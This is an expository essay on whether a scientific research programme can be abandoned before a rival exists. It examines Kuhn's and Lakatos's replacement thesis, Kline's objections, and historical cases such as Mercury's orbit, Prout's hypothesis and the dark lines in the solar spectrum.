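# Whether a research programme may be abandoned before a rival exists

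## What it means to abandon a research programme, and what counts as a rival

Scientists often keep a theory long after finding results that conflict with it. The standard example is Mercury. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, in a way that conflicts with Newton's mechanics unless another large body is disturbing the planet. Nobody found such a body. Astronomers knew about the discrepancy for decades, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), they did not collectively abandon Newton's mechanics until Einstein's theory came along.

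Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, and Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, both thought cases like this one showed that a scientific community gives up one framework of research only when it has another to adopt. This claim, known as the replacement thesis, was close to orthodoxy for a time. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, reported that nearly all recent philosophical work on the testing of theories assumed it, though he thought it false. He added that Hilary Putnam and Karl Popper had each claimed to have had the idea first.

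Whether a research programme may be abandoned before a rival exists depends a good deal on what counts as abandoning it and what counts as a rival. An astronomer in 1890 who privately believed Newton's theory was false but kept using it to compute orbits had abandoned it in one sense but not in another.

### Paradigms and research programmes

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the framework of achievements, assumptions and standards that a scientific community shares and works from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says that a paradigm serves to supply scientists with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Researchers ordinarily treat a mismatch between theory and observation as another puzzle, and if they fail to solve it, their colleagues blame them rather than the theory. A crisis begins when a mismatch resists solution for long enough, or matters enough, to shake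 confidence in the paradigm.

Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share central assumptions and a plan for developing them. The central assumptions form the "hard core", which in Newton's case consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer needs not only these laws but also assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the heavenly bodies, about how the atmosphere bends light, and much else. Lakatos called these further assumptions the "protective belt" because they shield the core from refutation. If a prediction made from the core and the belt together fails, they cannot both be true, but logic does not settle which to blame. People working in the programme agree to blame the belt. They revise it, perhaps by supposing an unseen planet, and leave the core alone.

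Every framework has anomalies, which are results that conflict with what it leads one to expect. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) remarked that scientists speak of anomalies where a philosopher might speak of refutations, and that when they cannot explain an anomaly they ignore it and turn to other problems. He therefore judged a programme by whether each new version of the theory predicts something new and whether at least some of those predictions come true, not by how many anomalies it has. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would reappear, and it reappeared as predicted after his death. A programme is degenerating when its new versions predict nothing new, or when their new predictions fail. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, explained the Hungarian rising of 1956 and the quarrel between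 Russia and China only after the event.

One can usually tell that a programme is degenerating without comparing it to a rival. Novelty depends partly on rivals, since Lakatos gave no credit for predicting what a competitor already predicts, but the main comparison is between a theory and its own predecessors. Scientists in a field may therefore have only a clearly degenerating programme to work with. The replacement thesis is a claim about what happens, or what ought to happen, in that situation.

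### The wording of the thesis

Kline stated the thesis in terms of acceptance. Scientists must compare a theory with nature, but "acceptance of an alternative theory" is also "a necessary condition for the rejection of a theory". The condition is only necessary, so a scientist who knows of an alternative need not accept it.

Larry Laudan and colleagues give a second formulation in *Scientific Change*, where they catalogued leading theorists' claims about how science changes so that historians could test them. Their Thesis 10 reads: "A set of guiding assumptions is never rejected unless an alternative set is available." "Guiding assumptions" is their neutral term for paradigms, research programmes and similar units, and they attribute the thesis to Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan himself and Paul Feyerabend. The attribution to Feyerabend is too strong if it rests on the 1965 essay that Kline quotes,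 because there he wrote that troublesome facts alone are "almost never" enough to eliminate a theory, which allows for exceptions.

The catalogue also contains a related claim, that empirical difficulties are never sufficient to make scientists reject a theory. The two claims are distinct, though easy to confuse. Someone could hold that failed predictions alone are never enough and still think that failed predictions combined with, say, an internal contradiction would be enough, even without an alternative theory.

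In a single paragraph of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) made two different claims, one about whether a rival is available and one about whether it is accepted. He wrote that scientists declare a theory invalid "only if an alternate candidate is available to take its place". A few lines later he wrote that the decision to reject one paradigm is "always simultaneously the decision to accept another". Suppose that a physicist in 1920 has concluded that Newton's theory is false and has read Einstein, but remains unpersuaded. This physicist is a counterexample to the claim about acceptance but not to the claim about availability. A physicist who rejects a theory when nobody has proposed an alternative is a counterexample to both. The availability claim is therefore harder to refute and fairer to test against history.

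Lakatos's wording shifted in a similar way. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) allowed no elimination "without the acceptance of a better theory". Two years later, in *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) wrote that there is no falsification "before the emergence of a better theory", which is closer to requiring only that a better theory be available. In both versions, a better theory must predict facts that the old one makes improbable or forbids, and explain whatever the old one got right. Observation must also bear out some of its new predictions, so a promising idea with no successes yet would not qualify.

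A looser notion of a rival works better for judging historical cases. In this sense, a rival is another framework that addresses the same problem and that people could have worked on at the time. A chemist who turns to botany has not adopted a rival framework, because botany does not answer the chemist's question. A theory that someone will propose thirty years later is not a rival either, nor is the bare conviction that something else must be true. The definition is deliberately loose so that if a field had no rival in this sense, it also had none that met Lakatos's three conditions, and the case bears on every version of the thesis.

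According to the catalogue, Kuhn held that competition between frameworks is the exception in science, while Lakatos held that it is the rule. If Lakatos was right, a rival nearly always exists, and history will offer few cases that test the thesis.

The thesis also covers only theories and larger frameworks, since scientists routinely drop single hypotheses without a replacement. Kline illustrates this with the absorption account of the dark lines in the solar spectrum. John Herschel and David Brewster thought that gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorb the missing light. James Forbes, an Edinburgh physicist, reasoned that light from the edge of the solar disc crosses more of that atmosphere and ought to show more and broader lines. He looked during an eclipse in 1836 and saw no difference. Brewster repeated the work and agreed that the account had failed and that no satisfactory one existed.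 A defender of Kuhn has to class this as the loss of a mere hypothesis. That is reasonable enough, but the account had guided Brewster's research for some time, and nobody has drawn a sharp line between a hypothesis of that sort and a small theory.

### Three ways to read it

Read as a description, the thesis is a claim about what scientists have done. Kuhn offered it partly as a generalisation from the historical record, and the "never" in Thesis 10 should be read the same way. One clear case of a community that rejected its framework with no rival available would refute the descriptive thesis.

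Others have read the thesis as normative, a rule about what scientists should do. Lakatos's "must" in 1968 sounds like a rule, and he thought that the astronomers were right to stay with Newton. A single historical exception does not refute a rule, because the scientists involved may have behaved badly. But it still counts for something on Lakatos's own view, because he objected to any theory of scientific rationality that made too much of the history of science look irrational. It is uncertain how far he meant the rule to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that he seems to have regarded giving up Marxism as permissible, perhaps even obligatory, whether or not anyone had a progressive theory of capitalism's fate to replace it. The entry concludes that he clearly opposed abandoning a progressive programme with nothing to replace it, but that it is much less clear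 that he opposed abandoning a degenerating one in the same circumstances.

The boldest reading is the constitutive one, on which anyone who drops a framework without taking up another has thereby stopped doing science. Kuhn wrote that "to reject one paradigm without simultaneously substituting another is to reject science itself." He acknowledged that some people, unable to tolerate a crisis, have left science for other occupations, and he thought this was the only kind of rejection that anomalies can produce by themselves. He also expected his generalisation to start as a report of fact and end up close to a tautology, much as Newton's second law came to seem irrefutable to those who worked with it.

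No historical case can count against the constitutive reading, because it counts every apparent exception as someone who has left science. The thesis therefore settles only what to call researchers after a framework fails and can't be used to predict what they will do. Lakatos similarly defined a theory in his 1970 text as "falsified" if and only if someone has proposed another theory that meets his three conditions. This definition makes "no falsification without a better theory" true by stipulation, but leaves open whether people may stop believing the old theory or stop working on it.

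### Rejecting, pursuing, using and shelving

In Kline's account, rejecting a theory means believing that it is false and beyond repair, which is stronger than admitting that it has an anomaly. Lakatos made much the same distinction between refutation and rejection. In his view, an astronomer could accept that Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory and still decline to remove it from the body of science.

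Scientists can reject a theory and still use it. Kline observed that physicists have rejected classical mechanics yet use it more often than the theory that displaced it. Sarwar and Fraser (2018), in a paper on what makes a theory scientific, distinguish between accepting, using and pursuing a theory. Accepting a theory means taking it as the best available description of its object. Using it means finding it a helpful tool, and people can use several conflicting theories at once. Satellite navigation, for example, uses classical mechanics for the orbits, quantum mechanics for the clocks and general relativity to correct for the effect of gravity on time. Pursuing a theory means thinking it worth developing further. Physicists pursue string theory even though the community has not accepted it, while nobody now develops the lunar theories that Euler, d'Alembert and Clairaut built on Newton's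 laws in the eighteenth century, though these still count as respectable science.

Defining acceptance in terms of the "best available" theory builds in a comparison, so a theory with no competitors could be the best available even if everybody believed it false. Ceasing to accept a theory in that sense would almost require a rival by definition. Kline's notion of rejection does not build in this comparison, so whether a theory can be rejected without a rival has to be settled by history and argument.

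Shelving is a milder step. Kuhn listed three ways a crisis can end: the old paradigm may solve the problem after all, a new paradigm may emerge and win acceptance, or no approach may solve the problem, so scientists label it and leave it for a later generation with better tools. In the third case, they stop work without judging the framework or replacing it. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in this, and his version of the replacement thesis allows it.

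An individual scientist can also abandon a programme while others continue it. In 1815 William Prout proposed anonymously that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at 35.5, did not fit. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and tried to purify them. The chemist Stas declared in 1860 that the idea had no foundation and gave up the programme. Marignac immediately replied that imperfect methods might explain the discrepancy, and William Crookes was still trying to rescue the idea in the 1880s. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school showed that two substances can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be physically different, which explained why chemical purification had failed.

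Lakatos, who tells this story, conceded that such setbacks lead most scientists to shelve or reject a programme and join another where success comes more easily. He denied that the programme was thereby "objectively eliminated". Elimination in this sense is a judgement on the theories' record, so even a general exodus of researchers would not establish it. Anyone testing the replacement thesis against what scientists did has to decide beforehand whether such departures count.

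### Four questions for judging a case

Much of the quarrel over particular episodes comes from leaving these distinctions unstated. Four questions bring them out.

1. Did the community accept the framework, or only pursue it? Dropping a speculative line of work that few people believed is a smaller matter than rejecting a theory on which a whole field relied, and the replacement thesis is mainly about the latter.

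2. Was a rival for the same problem available at the time? What matters is what people could have worked on then. Historians who know which theory eventually won can easily credit an earlier generation with an alternative it did not have.

3. Did people stop believing, stop using or stop working? The answers can differ within one episode, and they can differ between a few prominent scientists and everybody else. Evidence that laboratories closed or that papers ceased to appear shows the end of pursuit. It does not show that anyone had come to think the theory false.

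4. Did the field keep the problem? If researchers gave up a framework but went on regarding its central question as unanswered, they were left with a gap where a theory had been, and such cases bear most directly on the thesis. If they decided that the question was confused or no longer worth asking, there was nothing left for a rival to be a rival about.

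## Why Kuhn and Lakatos held that a framework falls only to a better one

Kuhn gave his reasons in "The Response to Crisis", the eighth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Lakatos gave his in a long 1970 paper, which he wrote partly to defend the rationality of scientific change against Kuhn. Both started by observing that scientists keep working with theories that conflict with known facts, and both concluded that scientists don't simply drop a theory when an experiment contradicts it. The rest of their arguments differ and support slightly different conclusions.

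### Kuhn's appeal to history

Kuhn began by generalising from past cases. Scientists who face a severe and lasting anomaly may lose faith in their paradigm and consider alternatives, he wrote, but they do not renounce it. In every case he knew of in which scientists had overthrown a theory, they had compared it with another theory as well as with nature.

The remark about losing faith limits the claim a good deal. Kuhn observed that in some revolutions the new idea appeared almost as soon as the trouble did. Antoine Lavoisier overturned the theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. When he left a sealed note with the French Academy, chemists had been studying the theory's weight relations thoroughly for less than a year, and Joseph Priestley had not yet published the work that showed how much trouble the theory was in. Such episodes hardly test the replacement thesis,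 because a rival existed before anyone had much reason to give up the old theory. In other revolutions, including those of Copernicus and Einstein, considerable time passed between the first sense of breakdown and the new paradigm. Kuhn also quotes Wolfgang Pauli's despair at the state of physics shortly before the new quantum theory of 1925. Kuhn says a scientist in that position knows that the old rules cannot be quite right and applies them harder than ever to find out exactly where they fail.

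Kuhn allowed for a good deal of disbelief in a paradigm that had no rival, but he denied that a community would declare its paradigm invalid, or stop working within it, before it had another. Evidence that many physicists privately doubted a theory would therefore not refute him. To do that, a critic has to find a field that stopped relying on its framework before it had a replacement.

Kuhn's choice of cases is also a problem. He was writing a book about scientific revolutions, and he said he was most concerned with crises that end in a new paradigm. Ptolemy's astronomy, phlogiston theory and Newton's physics all had successors, and their overthrow is famous because of those successors. A framework that scientists gave up without replacing it would be much less likely to appear in such a sample. The generalisation may still be true, but a search for exceptions should look beyond revolutions.

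Kuhn had a further reason for doubting that anomalies alone lead to rejection, which came from applying the thesis to philosophy. His historical examples conflict with the theory that facts refute theories. If he was right about how people respond to anomalies, philosophers who held that theory would not abandon it because of the examples. They would patch it, as scientists do. He noted that many of the patches were already in print. He thought the examples could be more than an irritant only if they helped a new account of science to emerge, one in which they caused no trouble.

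Kuhn can consistently hold that his own theory of science falls only to a better one, but that would make it very hard to dislodge. A critic who found a field that had dropped its paradigm with nothing in its place would have found only an anomaly, and would still need to offer a rival theory of science. Philosophers need not accept this requirement, because Kuhn's claim was partly about what scientists never do, and historians can check such a claim without having a better theory of their own.

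### Every theory has anomalies

Kuhn also argued that a paradigm gives scientists work only because it leaves problems unsolved. Geometric optics, which treats light as rays, is one of the very few theories that ever seemed to have solved all its problems, and it soon stopped yielding research questions and became a tool for engineers. One scientist can see any unsolved problem as a puzzle while another sees it as evidence against the theory. Priestley thought he had solved a puzzle within the phlogiston theory, but Lavoisier saw the same finding as evidence against it. The physicists Lorentz and FitzGerald treated the problems of fitting Newton's and Maxwell's theories together as puzzles, while Einstein took them as evidence that something was wrong with those theories. Kuhn concluded that either no theory ever meets a counterinstance, his word for a fact that counts against a theory, or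 all theories meet them all the time.

Scientists therefore cannot reject every theory that conflicts with some fact, because they would have no theories left. A believer in refutation has to say that only severe conflicts count, and then needs some way to measure severity. Kuhn's remarks on what makes an anomaly serious suggest that a general measure will be hard to find. Sometimes an anomaly calls a paradigm's basic laws into question. Sometimes it matters because it interferes with a practical application, as the errors in Ptolemy's astronomy did for people designing calendars. Certain facts about weight, which chemists had long regarded as a nuisance, became a source of crisis after new techniques for handling gases were developed. How long an anomaly has lasted also counts. Kuhn thought there was probably no fully general explanation of why scientists single out one anomaly for concerted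 attention.

This rules out instant rejection, but it gives less support to the replacement thesis, because a community can judge that a theory has failed too badly to keep even if nobody can write down a formula for "too badly". Kuhn relied on such judgements. He held that crises begin when scientists come to see an anomaly as more than just another puzzle. If they can judge an anomaly bad enough to throw the field into crisis, he needs a further argument to show that they could not judge it bad enough to reject the theory.

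### No research without a paradigm

Kuhn also argued that scientists who drop a paradigm without a substitute have nothing left to work with, because a paradigm supplies both the problems and the standards for solving them. He therefore equated dropping it with giving up science. In his view, colleagues will regard someone who does this as "the carpenter who blames his tools." The proverb is fair in ordinary research, because anyone trying to solve a puzzle has to assume that the paradigm is sound. Otherwise they would have no reason to expect a solution.

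Kuhn said that there is no research without a paradigm once a field has found its first one, a condition people often leave out when they report this argument. Before then, people do research without one. He also said that research during a crisis is much like this early research, except that the disagreements are smaller and more clearly defined. As a crisis deepens, scientists modify the paradigm in more and more different ways, until few of them agree on what it is. They begin to doubt even the standard solutions to problems they had thought solved. Copernicus complained that the astronomers of his day were like an artist who takes hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with a monster.

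These concessions weaken the argument, and Kline, for one, was not persuaded by it. If people could do research before their field had a paradigm, it is not obvious why a mature field could not return to that condition for a while. A field in deep crisis is already close to it. Kuhn could reply that scientists in a crisis still share much more than their predecessors did, including instruments, mathematics and a large stock of accepted results. But they would still have most of those things if they gave up the paradigm.

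Kuhn also allowed that a crisis could end with the problem shelved and no new paradigm. He presumably meant that scientists then keep the old paradigm for everything else, which makes sense when the problem is one among many. But he also said that when an anomaly keeps resisting solution, many of the field's leading people may come to see solving it as the subject matter of their discipline. If the field then shelves that problem, it has set aside what these people regarded as its main business, without a new paradigm to replace the old one. Kuhn would say that the field has not rejected its paradigm, but it might be hard to tell this from how its researchers now spend their time.

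### The Moon and Mercury

The best-known examples of patience with anomalies come from Newton's astronomy. The Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth, circles the Earth about once every nine years. Newton's calculation gave only half the observed motion. Kuhn relates that Europe's best mathematical physicists failed for sixty years to remove the discrepancy, and that some occasionally proposed changing Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Kuhn overstates when he says that nobody took these proposals very seriously, since Alexis Clairaut favoured such a change for a time. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the law could stand, because the fault lay in how earlier calculations had applied it.

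The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was much smaller. Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, reported in 1859 that Mercury's closest point to the Sun was advancing by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to about 43 arcseconds, or little more than a hundredth of a degree. Einstein derived the unexplained 43 arcseconds from general relativity in November 1915, fifty-six years after Le Verrier's report. Lakatos wrote that astronomers accepted the anomaly eighty-five years before they treated it as a falsification of Newton's theory. That is too long if one counts from 1859, since even the eclipse observations that made Einstein famous came only sixty years later, in 1919.

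The two cases support Kuhn's doubts about measuring the severity of an anomaly. The error of a factor of two turned out to be a mistake in applying Newton's theory, while the discrepancy that only careful astronomers could detect required a new theory of gravity. If astronomers had judged anomalies by size, they would have given up Newton's theory in the 1740s and seen no cause for concern in the 1890s. Newton's prediction for the speed of sound was also wrong for a long time, and the solution came unexpectedly from experiments on heat done for another purpose.

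The cases give much weaker support to the claim that scientists keep a framework because they have no rival. Newton's astronomy was very successful throughout, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule. Astronomers had good reason to expect that they would solve the next difficulty as they had solved earlier ones, which explains their patience whether or not anyone had an alternative. In the case of the Moon, some people did propose an alternative, a modified law of gravity, but the profession stayed with Newton. Kuhn says the problem with Mercury played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity. The replacement thesis would make a difference where a framework was failing generally and its supporters kept it for lack of anything better, but neither episode fits that description.

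### Why Lakatos thought an anomaly could not do the job

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a posthumous collection, Lakatos (1978) made up a story to show how much room a theory's defenders have to explain away failed predictions. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, and the planet strays from it. He suggests that an unknown planet, too small for any existing telescope to see, is pulling it off course. An astronomer spends three years getting a bigger telescope built and finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unknown planet, but a satellite detects no cloud. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite detects no field. The physicist never has to conclude that Newton was wrong. He may think of another explanation, or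 everybody may forget the affair.

He can go on like this because Newton's laws predict a planet's path only on the assumption that nothing else is affecting it. Philosophers call this assumption a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. No finite search can prove that nothing else in the universe is affecting the planet. The observations contradict only the laws and the clause together, so the physicist can always give up the clause and keep the laws.

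One response, which Lakatos found in Popper's work and called naive, is for scientists to propose specific disturbing factors, test for each, and agree to treat the clause as established after they have failed to find one enough times. The anomaly then counts against the laws. Lakatos objected that such decisions are reckless and that the history of science would look irrational if they were the standard. Astronomers had tested the clause reasonably well in Mercury's case and still did not reject Newton. By the same standard, other scientists had been far too hasty. Galileo accepted the Copernican system despite abundant evidence against a rotating Earth. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543, astronomers could not detect the small shifts in the stars' positions that a moving Earth ought to produce. They first measured one in 1838, long after they had stopped doubting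 that the Earth moves.

Lakatos proposed that scientists should put off assigning blame when predictions fail. They should treat the laws, the ceteris paribus clause and the assumed starting conditions as equally open to question, and try replacing each in turn. If a replacement leads to new predictions and some of them come true, they have found the faulty part and can discard it. Lakatos called this slower than Popper's method but possibly safer. His slogan that there is no falsification before a better theory emerges follows directly, since on this view scientists locate the error by finding the better theory. Popper had remarked that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they falsify one, and Feyerabend that in some cases they cannot refute a theory without an alternative. Lakatos said that they must always have one. Refutation without an alternative, he wrote, shows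 "nothing but the poverty of our imagination in providing a rescue hypothesis".

The argument works for locating an error, because a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions was false, and a successful replacement usually does. But scientists can know that at least one of their assumptions is wrong without knowing which, and they can come to suspect the central laws because their attempts to replace everything else have failed.

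The remark about imagination also applies when a rival exists, which Lakatos did not want. Even after Einstein's success, an ingenious Newtonian in 1920 could have invented another hidden influence to explain Mercury. Lakatos would answer that the invention would be worthless unless it predicted something new. That standard is reasonable, but a Newtonian in 1890 could have applied it just as well, before Einstein's theory existed. If a long run of worthless rescues counts against a framework that has a rival, it should also count to some extent against one that has none.

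### What a successor has to achieve

Lakatos held that a better theory must make new predictions (which he called excess content), explain the old theory's successes, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. According to Lakatos, Galileo's theory that bodies on Earth naturally move in circles failed the first condition, because it ruled out nothing that Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy had not already ruled out. The theory that Bohr, Kramers and Slater published in 1924 met the first condition but failed the third, because experiments contradicted all its new predictions. Einstein's theory of gravity met all three. It explained Newton's successes and predicted that light bends near large masses, which observations during an eclipse confirmed.

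Logicians can check at once whether a theory has excess content, but confirming that content may take indefinitely long. Lakatos warned that a new programme might need decades before it made successful predictions. During that time scientists have a rival to work on, but the old theory has not yet been falsified in his sense. If he also meant that scientists should not reject the old theory until the new one has succeeded, they might have to wait decades to reject it.

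The anomaly in Mercury's orbit does not fit these conditions neatly. Lakatos originally counted a prediction as novel only if nobody already knew the fact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, and astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. On that rule, Einstein's most famous explanatory success did nothing to make his programme progressive, although a footnote in the 1970 paper extends the word "prediction" to facts already known. Elie Zahar, who wrote a study of the Copernican revolution with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact can count as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's central assumptions were not designed to explain it. Zahar and Lakatos held that Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems and that it explained Mercury's orbit as well. Zahar's amendment gives the result that most physicists would want, but it makes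 the verdict depend on what a theory's author was trying to do.

Lakatos himself saw another difficulty. Suppose somebody adds to Newton's theory a correct new claim about the melting point of an alloy, unrelated to the rest of the theory. The combination keeps all of Newton's successes and predicts something new, and the prediction turns out to be correct, but nobody would say the combination had falsified Newton. Lakatos admitted that he had to require a closer connection between the old assertions and the new ones, and that this brought back the vague appeal to simplicity he had hoped to avoid.

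Even with these repairs, the conditions cover only the replacement of one theory by another, and the new theory may be the next version in the same programme, with the same hard core and a better protective belt. When an astronomer adds a newly discovered planet to the calculations and the predictions improve, he has falsified the earlier version of Newton's theory in Lakatos's sense and strengthened Newton's programme. "No falsification before the emergence of a better theory" is therefore, in the first instance, a rule about versions of a theory. The claim that scientists should keep a hard core until another programme can take its place needs a separate argument.

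Lakatos argued that anomalies cannot give scientists a reason to prefer one programme to another, because every programme has them. Within a year of the publication of Einstein's special theory of relativity, the physicist Walter Kaufmann reported results that contradicted it, and general relativity has known anomalies too. If scientists dropped programmes for having anomalies, they would have had as much reason to drop Einstein's as Newton's. Confirmed new predictions do distinguish the two, however many scientists have lost confidence in either. When one programme keeps producing such predictions and its competitor only explains results after they are known, scientists have an objective reason to move to the first. Lakatos did not put this argument in terms of probability, because he agreed with Popper that every theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence.

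This explains why a rival's progress is a good reason to leave a programme, but it does not show that it is the only good reason. A programme's long failure to predict anything new is just as objective, and anyone can observe it without looking at a rival. A rival gives scientists an alternative, which matters a great deal when they are deciding what to work on, but less when they are deciding whether the old programme is any good.

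### Whether Lakatos held the full thesis

In 1983 Ian Hacking read Lakatos as holding that scientists do not, and should not, abandon a theory unless a better one exists. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden doubt this reading in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in June 2026. They point out that the view would be strange if it covered programmes in advanced decay, because it would mean that people do better to accept a theory that shows every sign of being false than to admit that they do not know. The ancient sceptics, by contrast, thought it better to believe nothing than to believe something false.

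Musgrave and Pigden's main evidence is what Lakatos said about Marxism. They think he would have let people give it up without another theory of where capitalism is heading. In his 1973 talk he said Marxism had wrongly predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, that socialist countries would be free of revolutions, and that their interests would never conflict. When living standards rose instead, Marxists devised a theory of imperialism to explain the rise. Musgrave and Pigden add that Lakatos probably agreed with Popper that no one can predict the large-scale course of history. On that view, no progressive programme could ever predict the fate of capitalism, so anyone who had to wait for one before giving up Marxism could never give it up.

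The passage does not settle the matter, because Lakatos called Marxism degenerating without explicitly saying that Marxists ought to leave it. Shortly afterwards in the same talk, he said that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, and that there is no refutation without a better theory. Hacking could also cite the 1970 paper, where Lakatos wrote that we eliminate a metaphysical framework, such as Descartes's picture of the universe as clockwork, if it degenerates in the long run "and there is a better, rival, metaphysics to replace it". Strictly, this gives one case in which we eliminate a framework and does not rule out others. Still, if Lakatos had thought degeneration was enough, he would have had little reason to add the second condition.

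Another passage in the 1970 paper favours Musgrave and Pigden more clearly than the one they rely on. Lakatos wrote there that we "accept" a series of theories as scientific only if each new theory predicts something that its predecessor did not, and that otherwise we "reject" the series as pseudoscientific. Rejecting a series in this way requires no rival, only a comparison between a theory and the one before it.

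Most plausibly, Lakatos had two verdicts and never fully explained how they were related. He required a successor before calling a theory falsified, but he would call a programme unscientific if it had merely stopped predicting anything new. He could therefore call Marxism unscientific without calling it falsified. This reading also fits his purposes, since he wanted a test that would classify Soviet Marxism as pseudoscience, and he is unlikely to have wanted to wait for a better theory of history before reaching that result.

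### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos did not think that either verdict obliges a scientist to do anything. He said that his task was to appraise programmes, not to advise researchers or their funders, and that people may persist with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend, who held that no set of methodological rules fits all of the best science, answered with a dilemma. If the appraisals are binding, scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop supporting them. This would end programmes that might have recovered, so Lakatos would be ruling out some of the best science, which was his own complaint against Popper. If the appraisals are not binding, they forbid nothing, and his method hardly differs from "anything goes". Musgrave and Pigden compare it to a police force that may call people criminals but may never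 arrest anyone. They report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many threats to demolish him but no developed reply, and they regard the problem as still open.

A project from Lakatos's own circle shows that he had good reason to be wary of binding appraisals. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, published a study of attempts to explain differences in average IQ scores between groups. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme then took the lead, so a funding body that had acted on Urbach's judgement would have backed the wrong programme.

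If Lakatos gave no advice, then he did not advise anyone to stay with a programme until a better one appeared. A researcher who leaves a degenerating programme without another to join breaks none of his rules. On a strict reading, neither does one who leaves a progressive programme, though Lakatos plainly thought this would be a mistake if there were no better one to join. His thesis concerns what scientists may say about a theory's standing, so they may stop working on it whenever they like.

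### How the two theses differ

Kuhn and Lakatos both believed that anomalies alone do not bring down a framework, and Kuhn thought Lakatos had vindicated him and merely changed the vocabulary. But Kuhn was describing how communities behave, while Lakatos was setting a standard that a community could fail to meet. Lakatos accused Kuhn of making the choice between theories something like a religious conversion, won by the side with more followers and louder voices.

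The difference affects what each would accept as a replacement. Kuhn asked for an alternative that a community is able to adopt. If chemists all moved to a new theory that had not yet made a single successful prediction, they would satisfy Kuhn's thesis, but Lakatos would say that nothing had yet falsified the old theory. Kuhn also thought that scientists generally look for alternatives once a crisis has loosened the rules of normal research. Lakatos thought that was much too late. He wanted scientists to propose competitors all the time, because if no theory can fall until someone has produced a better one, then inventing better ones is urgent even when the current theory is doing well.

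Kuhn and Lakatos would also respond differently to a field that has lost confidence in its only framework. Kuhn could say that the field was in crisis, but he had no separate test for whether the loss of confidence was justified, and he held that anyone who gave up the framework without a replacement was giving up science. Lakatos could judge from the programme's record of predictions that it was degenerating, even if it had no rival. He would not call it falsified, but he had no objection in principle if its researchers, having admitted how badly it was doing, chose to work on something else.

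## Arguments for rejecting a theory with nothing to put in its place

Kuhn and Lakatos both argued that because no experiment compels scientists to give up a theory, only a better theory can overturn it. Kline thought this was a plain mistake in reasoning. He also noticed that the claim was popular even though people had offered little argument for it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), for example, Larry Laudan makes it one of his main principles that scientists must always evaluate a theory by comparing it with its competitors, but he never explicitly argues for this. Kline therefore had to construct the best case he could from Kuhn's remarks before criticising it.

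### The gap in the argument from Duhem

The case that Kline put together has six steps.

1. Every theory faces anomalies at all times.
2. If any anomaly were enough to reject a theory, scientists ought to reject every theory, which is absurd.
3. Anyone who thinks that a theory can fail by comparison with nature alone must therefore separate the anomalies that falsify it from those that are merely unsolved problems.
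4. A failed prediction shows only that either the theory or one of the auxiliary assumptions in its protective belt is false.
5. Nobody can therefore prove that an anomaly falsifies the theory and not an auxiliary assumption.
6. Comparison with nature is therefore never enough for rejection, and scientists need an alternative theory as well.

Step 4 comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In the passage Kline was reconstructing, Kuhn relied less on Duhem's point than on the difficulty of defining degrees of falsification. Kline found the argument from degrees too weak, because Kuhn barely defended his assumptions that his opponents need such degrees and that nobody can define them. Kline thought Duhem's point was what really persuaded Kuhn.

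Kline granted that nobody can conclusively falsify a theory. But step 6 follows only if rejecting a theory without a rival requires conclusive falsification, and he found no argument for that in Kuhn or anyone else. People often give up beliefs on evidence that leaves some room for doubt. Scientists could likewise reject a theory if they had shown its auxiliary assumptions to be extremely probable.

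An exchange from the 1960s helps Kline's case. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, had argued that scientists can sometimes establish the auxiliary assumptions well enough to refute a hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that physical space is Euclidean. Laudan replied that the assumptions were only probable, so no scientist was forced to give up the hypothesis. But he granted that experimental evidence might well cause a rational person to stop expounding it. This concession is enough for Kline, because evidence that would lead a rational person to stop defending a hypothesis gives that person a reason to reject it, even if there is no other hypothesis to defend.

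Kline also suggested that Kuhn may have insisted on conclusive falsification because he assumed that scientists who reject a theory on its own record can never go back to it, and so should be certain first. Kline answered that rejection isn't permanent on Kuhn's account either. A community can reject a theory at one time and accept it at another, and this should be just as possible if the community had no replacement in between.

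The dark lines in the solar spectrum provide an example, though Kline does not use them for this purpose. In 1836 Forbes and Brewster gave up the idea that gases around the Sun absorb the missing light. The idea was broadly right, and in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff explained the lines by absorption in the Sun's atmosphere. As Kline would expect, the rejection did not stop anyone from returning to the idea. But Lakatos could fairly point out that, for more than twenty years, anybody who trusted the 1836 verdict had one less reason to work on it.

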